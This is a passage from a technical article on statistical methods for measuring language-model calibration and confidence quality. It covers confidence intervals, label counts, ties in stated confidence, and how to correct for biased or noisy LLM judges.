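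The Wilson interval avoids this. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency, derives it by turning a hypothesis test around. For each possible true accuracy, ask whether the observed result would be surprising, and keep the values for which it would not. The standard error comes from the accuracy under consideration and not from the observed one, so it doesn't vanish when every answer is right. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the result is

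center = ( a + z²/2n ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

half-width = z × √( a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n² ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

| Right answers | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% |
| 40 of 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 84% | 76% to 83% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these intervals on 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, also did poorly, while the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one did well. All these methods assume that the answers are independent. If a test asks several questions about each passage of text, the answers about one passage tend to be right or wrong together,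 so 50 labels give less information than 50 independent ones would. For such tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the groups.

You can check calibration in a bin by comparing the Wilson interval for accuracy with the average stated confidence. If the model states 95% on average and gets 40 of 50 answers right, the interval's upper end is 89%, so the model is overconfident. If it states 85%, that falls inside the interval, and the 50 answers don't show whether the model is calibrated.

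This works for one bin chosen in advance. A tester who checks ten bins has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The simplest fix is to use 99.5% intervals for ten bins, which keeps the total risk below 5%. For 40 correct answers out of 50, that widens the interval from 67–89% to 61–91%.

### An interval for the whole calibration error

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, estimate the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across all the bins at once. This is the square of the root-mean-square error used for Humanity's Last Exam. Squares are easier to handle than absolute values because the inflation can be removed exactly.

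For each answer, let u be the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence score. The ordinary squared gap in a bin is the square of the average u. Multiplied out, it contains the product of every pair of answers, including each answer paired with itself. The products of different answers average zero if the model is calibrated, but an answer's product with itself is a square and never negative. Those squares cause the inflation, so Sun and colleagues leave them out:

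T = (1/N) × Σ over bins [ 1 / (n(b) − 1) ] × Σ over pairs i ≠ j in bin b of uᵢ × uⱼ

Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.8 confidence and three are right. The values of u are 0.2 three times and −0.8 twice, so their average is −0.2 and the ordinary squared gap is 0.04. Leaving out the self-products gives −0.02. A true squared error can't be negative, but an estimate that averages zero for a calibrated model must sometimes fall below zero. Here the average is exactly zero when the six possible results are weighted by their probabilities for a calibrated model.

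The harder part is the interval. If the model is miscalibrated, the random error in T shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as it does for most averages. If the model is calibrated, it shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N for a fixed number of bins. The method therefore builds a normal interval around T, adjusts it so that it contains no negative values, and includes zero only when T is small enough for a calibrated model to have produced it. For confidence scores between 0 and 1, bins of width w and a 5% significance level, the cutoff works out to

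T < 1.645 × 0.258 / ( N × √w )

Taking the square root of both ends turns the result into an interval for the root-mean-square error. If the interval contains zero, the tester can't reject the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. With 20 bins and 100 labels, the interval contains zero whenever the estimated root-mean-square error is below about 14%. With 500 labels, the cutoff is about 6%. If a model's true error equals the cutoff, the test will fail to detect the miscalibration about half the time.

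Sun and colleagues applied the method to four open language models on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Their test found only Llama-2-7b-chat significantly miscalibrated. It had the highest ordinary ECE, 37% with 20 bins. The other three models had ECEs of 14%, 9% and 7%, which also look like miscalibration, but 100 labels in 20 bins is only five per bin. As shown above, a calibrated model can reach an ECE of 13% with that few.

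The bootstrap, which many calibration papers use for their error bars, can lead to the opposite conclusion from the same data. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval for the calibration error was 3.0% to 11.3%, which excludes zero, while Sun and colleagues' own interval was 0% to 8.3%. The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the whole population, but even a calibrated model's confidence differs from its accuracy within a sample. In simulations with 100 answers, bootstrap intervals for nearly calibrated models missed the true calibration error far more often than they should have.

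None of these intervals covers errors that would remain with unlimited labels. Sun and colleagues give the example of errors caused by test questions the model saw in training. When they mixed training images into an image classifier's test set, the estimated calibration error fell, and it was close to zero when they used only training images.

### "No miscalibration found" is not "calibration shown"

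As Sun and colleagues write, a model provider whose interval touches zero can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. This claim is weak when labels are scarce, because a provider could make nearly any model pass by testing it on 20 answers. The Alzheimer's model passed, but its interval also includes a calibration error of 8%, which might matter a lot to a doctor.

Large samples have the opposite problem. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) discuss the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard check in medicine that groups predictions into bins and compares expected with observed counts. With enough data, the test rejects practically every model, including ones that are good enough to use, because no real model is perfectly calibrated. In their example, predictions of low birth weight failed the test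 although the calibration curve was very close to the diagonal.

Both problems come from testing whether the error is exactly zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest reversing the hypotheses. The tester chooses a tolerance, say 5 percentage points, and assumes at the start that the model is off by more than that. The data count as evidence of calibration only if the entire confidence interval lies within the tolerance, which contradicts that assumption. If a model states 80% and gets 400 of 500 right, the interval of 76% to 83% shows that it is calibrated to within 5 points at 80%. With 40 right out of 50, the observed accuracy is the same, but the interval reaches down to 67%, so the result shows calibration only to within 13 points.

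Dimitriadis and colleagues construct a band that contains the true calibration curve at every confidence score simultaneously, with 95% confidence or any other chosen level. They assume only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If the data strongly contradict this, the band's upper and lower edges cross. A model passes if the whole band stays within the tolerance of the diagonal. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the bands and the reversed test to forecasts of quantities other than yes-or-no outcomes.

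Dimitriadis and colleagues say that the bands need at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow, and a rough calculation for separate bins gives a similar number. Suppose a model states 80% and is right exactly 80% of the time. The tester needs about 670 labels for answers given at 80% confidence to have an 80% chance that the entire 95% interval will fall within 5 points of the stated figure. Testing ten confidence levels this way would take about 6,700 labels. So neither 50 nor 500 labels can show that a model is calibrated at every confidence level, unless the tolerance is very generous.

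### Planning how many labels to collect

Finding a large error takes far fewer labels. Suppose a model states 90% and a tester wants to know whether its accuracy is really as low as 80%. The test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if the true figure is 90%, and should detect the problem 80% of the time if the true figure is 80%. This second probability is the power of the test. The required number of labels is approximately

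n = [ ( 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2) ) / ( 0.9 − 0.8 ) ]² ≈ 86

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. (Because the number of right answers has to be a whole number, the exact power with 86 labels is slightly below 80%.) The answer depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| True accuracy behind a stated 90% | Labels needed at that confidence |
|---|---|
| 70% | 24 |
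| 80% | 86 |
| 85% | 316 |
| 88% | about 1,860 |

Solving the formula for the gap shows that, at a stated confidence of 90%, a tester can reliably detect a gap of about 13 points with 50 labels and about 4 points with 500. The labels must all be at the same confidence level. A tester who spreads 500 labels evenly over ten bins has 50 in each, and could miss a 10-point error in any of them.

People tend to read too much into a perfect score. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to each of 30 answers and gets them all right. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would still do this 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.042), so the result only just rules out an error rate near 10% at the usual 5% level. As a rule of thumb, n successes without a failure are consistent with an error rate of up to 3/n. For 30 answers that is 10%, ten times the 1% implied by the stated confidence. To support a stated 99%,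 a tester would need about 300 right answers in a row.

Comparing two models can take fewer labels than measuring either one precisely. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) examined how many labels it takes to see that a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, has a lower ECE than its assistant version. At least 97.5% of random subsets had to rank the two models correctly, and the average number of labels needed was below 200 in eight of nine settings. Those pairs differ a lot in calibration, so two similar models would need more. Sun and colleagues could separate calibration errors of 5.2% and 7.7% with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, a standard image set, but their intervals were still more than 1.5 percentage points wide.

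### When the model uses only a few confidence values

This planning assumes that the labels fall at the confidence levels the tester needs to check, which is often hard to arrange when a model states its own confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to classify the 872 movie-review sentences in a test set called SST-2 as positive or negative, and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. It gave 95 for more than half of its answers. The pattern was similar on three other datasets and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it persisted when the models could reason first.

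These eight values occupy only four or five of ten equal-width bins, depending on which side of a boundary a value like 90% falls. The other bins stay empty however many answers the tester labels. In a random sample of 50 answers, about 25 or more would have a confidence of 95%, leaving about 25 or fewer for the other seven values. The sample might detect a serious problem at 95%, but a point on the reliability diagram at 65% or 70% would depend on a handful of answers. A tester can improve on this by choosing which answers to label instead of sampling at random.

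Bins with equal numbers of answers don't solve the problem either. Answers tied at 95% have no natural order, so a boundary that falls among them splits them arbitrarily. Treating each stated value as its own bin and giving it a Wilson interval is simpler.

Ties also affect the test for squared calibration error, because its cutoff assumes that the scores cover the whole range. If a model stated only 90% or 95%, two of 20 bins would hold all the answers, and T for a calibrated model would vary only about an eighth as much as the formula assumes. The right cutoff for 100 labels would then be a root-mean-square error of about 5% instead of 14%. The three language models that passed on the business ethics questions also stated their confidence in words, so if their scores were similarly bunched, the cutoff may have been too high for them.

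Merdjanovska and colleagues found that ties can even reverse a ranking of confidence methods. They used the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a tester discards the least confident ones. A larger area under the curve is better. On SST-2, discarding 23.6% of Qwen's answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%. The next possible threshold discarded 39.7% and gave 98.7%. There was nothing in between, because all the answers in the gap had the same confidence. To calculate the area, one can connect such points with a straight line or hold accuracy level until the next threshold. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the two rules, averaging over four datasets:

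| Confidence method | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 1st to 5th |
| Stated percentage | 0.758 | 0.713 | 2nd to 4th |
| Stated percentages for the two best guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 3rd to 2nd |
| Average stated percentage over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 4th to 1st |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 5th to 3rd |

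Token probabilities hardly ever tie, so the choice of rule doesn't affect them. Agreement among four samples produces at most four different scores and loses the most. Much of the loss probably comes from the right-hand end of the curve, where accuracy is 100% by convention once no answers are left. For example, suppose all four samples agree on 70% of the questions, and 75% of those answers are right. A straight line from that point to 100% gives an average accuracy of 87.5% over the last 70% of the curve, which adds almost 0.09 to the area. No tester could get that accuracy, because the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within the tied group.

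Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend using steps along the whole curve. This seems a little too strict between two ordinary thresholds, since a tester could discard some of the tied answers at random and end up fairly close to the straight line. At the end of the curve, discarding answers at random doesn't change accuracy, so steps are clearly correct there.

They also tried to remove the ties. When the model writes "95", it gives some probability to other digits in each position, and averaging over those digits produces a finer score. On SST-2 this raised the number of different scores from eight to 630. With more thresholds to choose from, a tester could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Across the four datasets, however, the model remained about as overconfident as before, with ECE moving only from 0.235 to 0.234.

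## When the automatic scorer and the confidence score share a bias

An automatic scorer can label ten thousand answers, which removes most of the sampling error that comes with fifty or five hundred human labels. But more answers don't average out the scorer's mistakes if those mistakes follow a pattern, and the worst case is when the confidence score follows the same pattern. For example, if the scorer tends to wrongly reject long answers, and the confidence score tends to be low for long answers, low confidence will seem to predict mistakes that the model never made.

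Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, argue that this shared bias has distorted published comparisons of confidence methods. They had four small open models answer questions from four datasets in one brief, complete sentence. They then measured the AUROC of eight confidence methods, changing only the scorer that decided which answers were right. Some of the seven scorers counted shared words, some compared numerical representations of meaning, and some were judges. The ranking of the confidence methods depended on the scorer.

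### How length affects both sides

One of the eight confidence methods was sequence probability, the product of an answer's token probabilities. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35.

ROUGE-L F1, a popular text-overlap scorer, also penalizes length. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's words in that series, recall is the share of the reference's words, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference has r words and an answer of L words contains them all in order, precision is r/L and recall is 1, so

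F1 = 2r / (L + r)

Many papers use a cutoff of 0.5, which an answer like this exceeds only if it is less than three times as long as the reference. If the question is where the Louvre is and the reference is "Paris", the scorer accepts "In Paris", with an F1 of 0.67, but rejects "The Louvre is in Paris", with 0.33. It also accepts "New York State" when the reference is "New York City". Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that most references in several popular question-answering datasets have only one or two words. The scorer will therefore often reject correct answers from a model that follows an instruction to write a full sentence.

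Santilli and colleagues used answer length alone as a confidence score, counting shorter answers as more confident. Length was competitive with real confidence methods under the text-overlap and meaning-comparison scorers, but ranked last under the judges.

Other confidence methods have the opposite length bias. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarization and grade-school mathematics. Confidence fell with length when measured by sequence probability but rose with length when measured by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A scorer that rejects long answers will therefore make sequence probability look better than perplexity, even if the two detect mistakes equally well.

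Answer quality sometimes does vary with length. In the mathematics problems, longer solutions were less accurate, probably because harder problems take more steps, while translation quality hardly varied with length. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, then subtract the prediction from each uncertainty score. Where quality does vary with length, they add back the part of the trend that reflects quality, which requires reference answers. The adjusted scores can rank answers, but they are no longer probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked unless they are converted back.

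### Independent and correlated errors

Santilli and colleagues distinguish scorer errors that are independent of confidence from those that are correlated with it. Errors are independent if neither the chance of rejecting a right answer nor the chance of accepting a wrong one changes with confidence. Otherwise they are correlated.

For independent errors, they derive what happens to AUROC. Let p be the share of accepted answers that are right, and q the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

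measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

The judge from the first section accepted 54 of 60 right answers and 10 of 40 wrong ones, so p is 54/64, q is 30/36, and the last factor is 0.68. With this judge, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.70.

The measured AUROC in this case is biased in the usual statistical sense. Santilli and colleagues call it "noisy but unbiased" in their main text but describe it as biased toward 0.5 in their appendix. An unbiased estimate would average 0.80 over many tests, but this one averages 0.70 however many answers the tester scores. The confidence methods still rank in the same order as long as p + q is greater than 1, because every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. The differences between methods shrink too, so it takes about twice as many answers to detect them with this judge as with perfect labels.

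Even the ranking of methods is reliable only when they are compared on the same answers, because p and q depend on the model's accuracy as well as on the judge. If the same judge scores a model that is right 90% of the time, the factor falls to 0.42, and a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.63. The more accurate model's confidence would then seem less informative even if the two models' true AUROCs were equal. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula, in which a scorer that flips each label with probability f multiplies the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2f. This matches the formula above only when half of the answers are right. With 90% right and one label in ten flipped, the formula above gives a factor of 0.49, while the simpler one gives 0.8.

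For calibration, what matters is accuracy within a confidence bin. If a is the true accuracy in a bin, then

measured accuracy = sensitivity × a + (1 − specificity) × (1 − a)

When the judge's errors are independent of confidence, it has the same sensitivity and specificity in every bin. With the judge above, a true accuracy of 90% appears as about 84%, 50% as about 58%, and 10% as about 32%. This flattens the reliability diagram, so a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident at high confidence and underconfident at low confidence. A model with 58% confidence in answers that are right half the time would look calibrated. Independent errors can therefore change which method has the lowest ECE, even though they don't change how methods rank by AUROC.

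When errors are correlated with confidence, sensitivity and specificity differ from bin to bin, and the measured curve can take almost any shape.

### A useless confidence score that looks good

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 60 of each are right. Its confidence is 0.6 for every short answer and 0.3 for every long one. Confidence is unrelated to correctness here, so the true AUROC is 0.5.

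Now suppose a scorer labels all the short answers correctly but rejects 30 of the 60 right long answers. It accepts 90 answers and rejects 110, which makes 9,900 pairs. The accepted answer has the higher confidence in 60 × 70 = 4,200 pairs and the lower in 30 × 40 = 1,200, and the other 4,500 are ties. The measured AUROC is (4,200 + 2,250) / 9,900 = 0.65.

For comparison, the middle column below shows a scorer that also wrongly rejects 30 right answers, but takes 15 from each group.

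| | True labels | 30 errors, spread evenly | 30 errors, all on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, short answers (confidence 0.6) | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Accuracy, long answers (confidence 0.3) | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.225 |

Both scorers agree with the truth on 85% of the answers. But when the scorer's errors all fall on long answers, the model appears perfectly calibrated, and its confidence seems to give some information about its mistakes. If its confidence were instead 0.3 for short answers and 0.6 for long ones, the same scorer would give an AUROC of 0.35. A tester comparing the two confidence methods would report a large difference between them, even though they are equally useless.

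### Which scorers agreed with people

To find out which scorers to trust, Santilli and colleagues had people check 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each of three datasets, with four people labeling each answer. Model-based judges agreed best with the human labels. These included the larger model Qwen2.5-72B, which they prompted to compare each answer with the reference, and AlignScore, a small model trained to check factual consistency. ROUGE-L recall with a cutoff of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in order, was next best. Recall ignores extra words, so it doesn't penalize length, but it accepts a list of guesses if one of them is right.

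These three scorers also ranked the confidence methods in similar orders. The others depended heavily on the cutoff, and some cutoffs gave nearly every answer the same label. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a judge where possible and checking it against human labels before applying it to a new task.

The recommendation seems right for short factual questions. But the annotators compared each answer with the reference and were told to ignore their own knowledge, so they would miss a wrong reference. The prompted judge and the model whose answers people checked were also both from the Qwen2.5 family, and the judge might have done worse on other models' answers.

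Santilli and colleagues also trained one of their probes on labels from the same Qwen2.5-72B judge that later scored the confidence methods. A probe trained this way can learn to predict the judge's mistakes, and these predictions count as successes when the same judge grades the probe. It is safer to test a trained predictor with labels from a different source, preferably people.

### Biases that judges may share with confidence scores

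Santilli and colleagues suggest that a model's choice of words could affect both its stated confidence and a judge's verdict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had already tested something close to this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers with human correctness labels, without changing the content. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's right answers when they were plain but only 73.7% when they were hedged. It also rejected 88.6% of the wrong answers when they were hedged, up from 82.1%. Human judges' accuracy hardly changed, at 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

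In that sample, 84.4% of GPT-4's answers were right. Suppose a model with the same accuracy hedged half of its answers at random, so that hedging carried no information about correctness. GPT-4o would accept about 81% of the plain answers and 64% of the hedged ones, and hedging would have an AUROC of about 0.61. If a judge like this graded free-text answers, a method that measures confidence by hedging words, like the one Tao and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions, could therefore look better than it is.

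The size of the bias varied a lot between judges. When correct answers were hedged, Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly.

These judges are old, but newer ones have biases too. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, designed tests for twelve biases. Many of the tests change something that should not affect the verdict, such as an answer's length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) used tests in the same format on five recent judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. Averaged over twelve tests, the median recent judge changed 9.7 of 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But most of Ye and colleagues' tests have the judge choose between two answers, and a judge given a reference answer may change its verdict less often.

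Santilli and colleagues also warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the confidence method, because its errors in the two roles are likely to be correlated. One possible reason is that judges favor text that is more predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found this in nearly all the judges it tested, whether or not they had written the text. If a model's token probabilities serve as the confidence score, the same model, acting as judge, may be most likely to accept the wrong answers that have the highest confidence.

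Using a different model from the same family as the scorer may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 comparisons with four families of open models, in which no judge saw its own answers. Answers still got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from other judges. Adjusting for length did not remove the effect, but adjusting for how predictable the judge found each answer reduced it by 61%. Predictability may not explain everything, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favored their own outputs even among the most predictable texts. None of these studies measured the effect when judges mark answers right or wrong against a reference answer, where it could be smaller.

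The low error rate of judges, which Santilli and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, is less reassuring when the model also makes few errors. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge accepts the 20 wrong answers with the highest confidence. The judge is right 98% of the time, but it has counted 40% of the model's mistakes as correct, including the ones that would best reveal overconfidence.

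### Testing for a shared bias

The most direct test is to have people label a sample of answers without seeing the confidence score or the judge's verdict. The tester then splits the sample into high-confidence and low-confidence answers and compares the judge's sensitivity and specificity in the two groups. Comparing the judge's overall agreement with the human labels can mislead, because agreement varies with the model's accuracy even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.75 agrees with people on 88.5% of answers when the model is right 90% of the time, but on 82.5% when it is right half the time.

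For example, suppose people label 100 high-confidence answers, of which 20 are wrong, and 100 low-confidence answers, of which 50 are wrong. The judge rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers at high confidence and 45 of the 50 at low confidence. Its specificity is 60% at high confidence (Wilson interval 39% to 78%) and 90% at low confidence (79% to 96%). This judge is clearly more likely to accept a wrong answer when confidence is high. If it accepts all the right answers, accuracy at high confidence will appear to be 88% when it is 80%.

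The tester should then make the same comparison between short and long answers. If the difference between high and low confidence disappears among answers of similar length, length is the likely cause.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 90% to 75%, a tester needs about 100 wrong answers in each group. If the model is right 90% of the time at high confidence, the tester has to label about 1,000 high-confidence answers to find 100 wrong ones.

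Some checks need no correctness labels. A tester can lengthen an answer or add a hedge without changing its meaning, then see whether the judge changes its verdict. If it does, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Someone still has to confirm that the meaning stayed the same, and the method finds only the biases the tester thinks to look for. A tester can also include answer length among the confidence methods, as Santilli and colleagues did. A high AUROC for length is a warning sign but not proof of bias. Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over several judges and still found answer length among the three best methods in 31% of their question-answering comparisons.

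They recommend computing AUROC separately with each judge and taking the mean, because the choice of a single scorer leaves room for manipulation. By choosing the most favorable scorer, they could raise the share of comparisons in which perplexity made the top three from 12.5% to 44%. With four judges, the random variation was about half as large as with one. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's quirks, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share, and most of the judges in the hedging study were biased in the same direction.

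The language-variation study by Xia and colleagues shows what a typical validation can and can't establish. They used GPT-4o as the judge, then had two people and GPT-5.5 check 200 of its correctness verdicts, 50 from each of four datasets. GPT-4o agreed with one person on 93% of the items and with the other on 90%, while the two people agreed on 93%. GPT-4o matched the people on 94.6% of the 186 items where they agreed. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was about as reliable overall as a human checker on these questions.

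The judge's 94.6% accuracy on 186 items is weak evidence about shared bias, because it leaves only about ten errors to examine. Even if eight of the ten fell in the less confident half of the answers, that wouldn't be clear evidence of a problem, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 11% of the time. The 186 items also leave out the 14 on which the people disagreed, which were probably harder for the judge too.

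But ten errors could change a result if they all fell on one kind of answer. In the example with 200 short and long answers, if the scorer marks ten correct long answers as wrong, AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the measured accuracy of long answers falls from 60% to 50%. On SciQ, one of Xia and colleagues' datasets, the average AUROC was 0.68 for sequence probability and 0.73 for P(True), also a gap of 0.05. Their 200 checks can't rule out that a shared bias produced this gap.

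If a judge's error rates vary with the confidence score, a correction that assumes constant rates will leave some of the distortion. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction that allows different rates for different groups of answers, but the tester has to know something about the judge's errors in each group.

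## Correcting calibration error for an unreliable judge

If a judge's error rates are the same at every confidence level, a tester who knows those rates can correct for them with simple arithmetic. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use this arithmetic to estimate ECE. They also show how to estimate the rates without gold labels when several labelers have labeled the same items. Their labelers were simulated annotators and people classifying photographs, but the mathematics applies to anything that gives yes-or-no verdicts, so we can treat a language model judge as one labeler.

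### Undoing the errors in one bin

Take the answers in one confidence bin and let m be the share that are right. Suppose the judge accepts right answers at rate b and wrong answers at rate a. In this notation, the last section's formula for measured accuracy becomes

reported accuracy = b × m + a × (1 − m) = a + (b − a) × m

Solving for m gives

m = (reported accuracy − a) / (b − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Here b is the judge's sensitivity and a is 1 minus its specificity, so the divisor b − a is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). If J is zero, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about m.

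*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction for a model's overall accuracy. Hanada and Futami apply it inside each bin and compute ECE from the results:

noise-corrected ECE = Σ over bins (n / N) × | (r − a) / (b − a) − conf |

Here n is the number of answers in the bin, r is the share the judge accepts, and conf is the mean confidence.

Suppose a lenient judge accepts half of the wrong answers (a = 0.5) and all of the right ones (b = 1). A model states 90% confidence on a group of answers and gets 60% of them right. The accuracy measured by the judge is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%, so the model appears overconfident by 10 points instead of 30. The correction recovers the true accuracy, (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 60%.

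A judge that makes both kinds of error flattens the reliability diagram, as the last section showed. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the reported accuracy is 0.2 + 0.7m. If a model is perfectly calibrated, answers given with 90% confidence appear right 83% of the time, and answers given with 30% confidence appear right 41% of the time. The model therefore looks overconfident by 7 points at 90% and underconfident by 11 points at 30%. The two kinds of error cancel only where m is a / (1 − J), which for this judge is about 67%.

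The correction also works on single verdicts. Hanada and Futami replace each acceptance with (1 − a) / J and each rejection with −a / J, which for this judge are 1.14 and −0.29. These values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they can't be probabilities, but they average 1 over the right answers and 0 over the wrong ones, as correct labels would.

The same correction works for the Brier score, because (c − y)² equals c² + y × (1 − 2c) when y is 0 or 1. In the lenient judge example, the true Brier score is 0.33, but the judge's verdicts give 0.17. Replacing y with the corrected average of 0.6 gives 0.81 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.33.

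### More answers and more votes

As more answers are scored, the reported accuracy converges to a + J × m instead of the true accuracy, m. With a million answers, the lenient judge would still report 80%, and the interval around that incorrect estimate would be very narrow.

Adding judges reduces the bias only in some cases. Suppose three judges each accept a wrong answer with probability a = 0.2 and a right answer with probability b = 0.9. Using their average share of acceptances as the accuracy gives the same bias as using one judge. A majority vote does better if the judges err independently. At least two of the three accept a wrong answer 10.4% of the time and a right answer 97.2% of the time, so the vote acts like one judge with a = 0.104 and b = 0.972. If a perfectly calibrated model gives answers with confidence 0.3, they appear to be right 36% of the time under the vote, compared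 with 41% under one judge. Hanada and Futami prove that any fixed way of combining verdicts acts like one judge with its own a and b. The bias disappears at every accuracy only if the combination never accepts a wrong answer and never rejects a right one.

### What the correction costs

Dividing by J also multiplies the random error by 1/J. Suppose the lenient judge scores 100 answers in a bin and accepts 80. The 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so the corrected 60% has a standard error of 8 points. With 100 gold labels, it would be 4.9 points. The tester therefore needs about 2.7 times as many judge verdicts as gold labels for the same precision. For a judge with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, J is 0.2 and the tester needs about 21 times as many. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

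ECE suffers twice, because random errors in the bins always push it up. Consider a perfectly calibrated model whose answers all have confidence near 0.8, and a judge with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9:

| Answers in each of ten bins | Expected ECE, gold labels | Expected ECE, raw verdicts | Expected ECE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.022 |

Correcting the judge's verdicts moves the estimated calibration error further from its true value of zero when there are 500 answers in total, but is clearly worth doing with 5,000. Hanada and Futami note that the correction does not always reduce the average error in small samples.

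These figures assume that the tester knows a and b exactly. If the lenient judge really accepts 50% of wrong answers but the tester believes it accepts 40%, the corrected accuracy is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 67% instead of 60%. If the tester believes it accepts 60%, the corrected accuracy is 50%. Scoring more answers doesn't reduce this error. A mistake in a changes the corrected accuracy most in bins where most answers are wrong, and a mistake in b changes it most in bins where most are right.

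*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how uncertain the rates can be even for a good judge. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so b was 0.871, a was 0.032 and J was 0.839. The Wilson interval for a is about 1% to 9%. If the same judge accepted 5% of the answers in a low-confidence bin, the corrected accuracy would be 2.1%, or 4.6% if a were really 1%. If a were 9%, the formula would give a negative accuracy, which testers usually replace with zero. The study applied the correction to 65,704 pairs and calculated the intervals by resampling the error rates as well as the papers, which seems the right approach.

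### Estimating the error rates from agreement

Testers usually estimate a and b by comparing the judge's verdicts with gold labels. Hanada and Futami ask what a tester can do without any gold labels.

With one judge, the answer is very little. Suppose confidence scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the judge accepts a share 0.35 + 0.3c of the answers with confidence c. Many different combinations of judge and model produce exactly this pattern:

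| Judge accepts wrong answers | Judge accepts right answers | True accuracy at confidence c | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.3125 + 0.375c | 0.156 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.25 + 0.5c | 0.125 |
| 35% | 65% | c | 0 |

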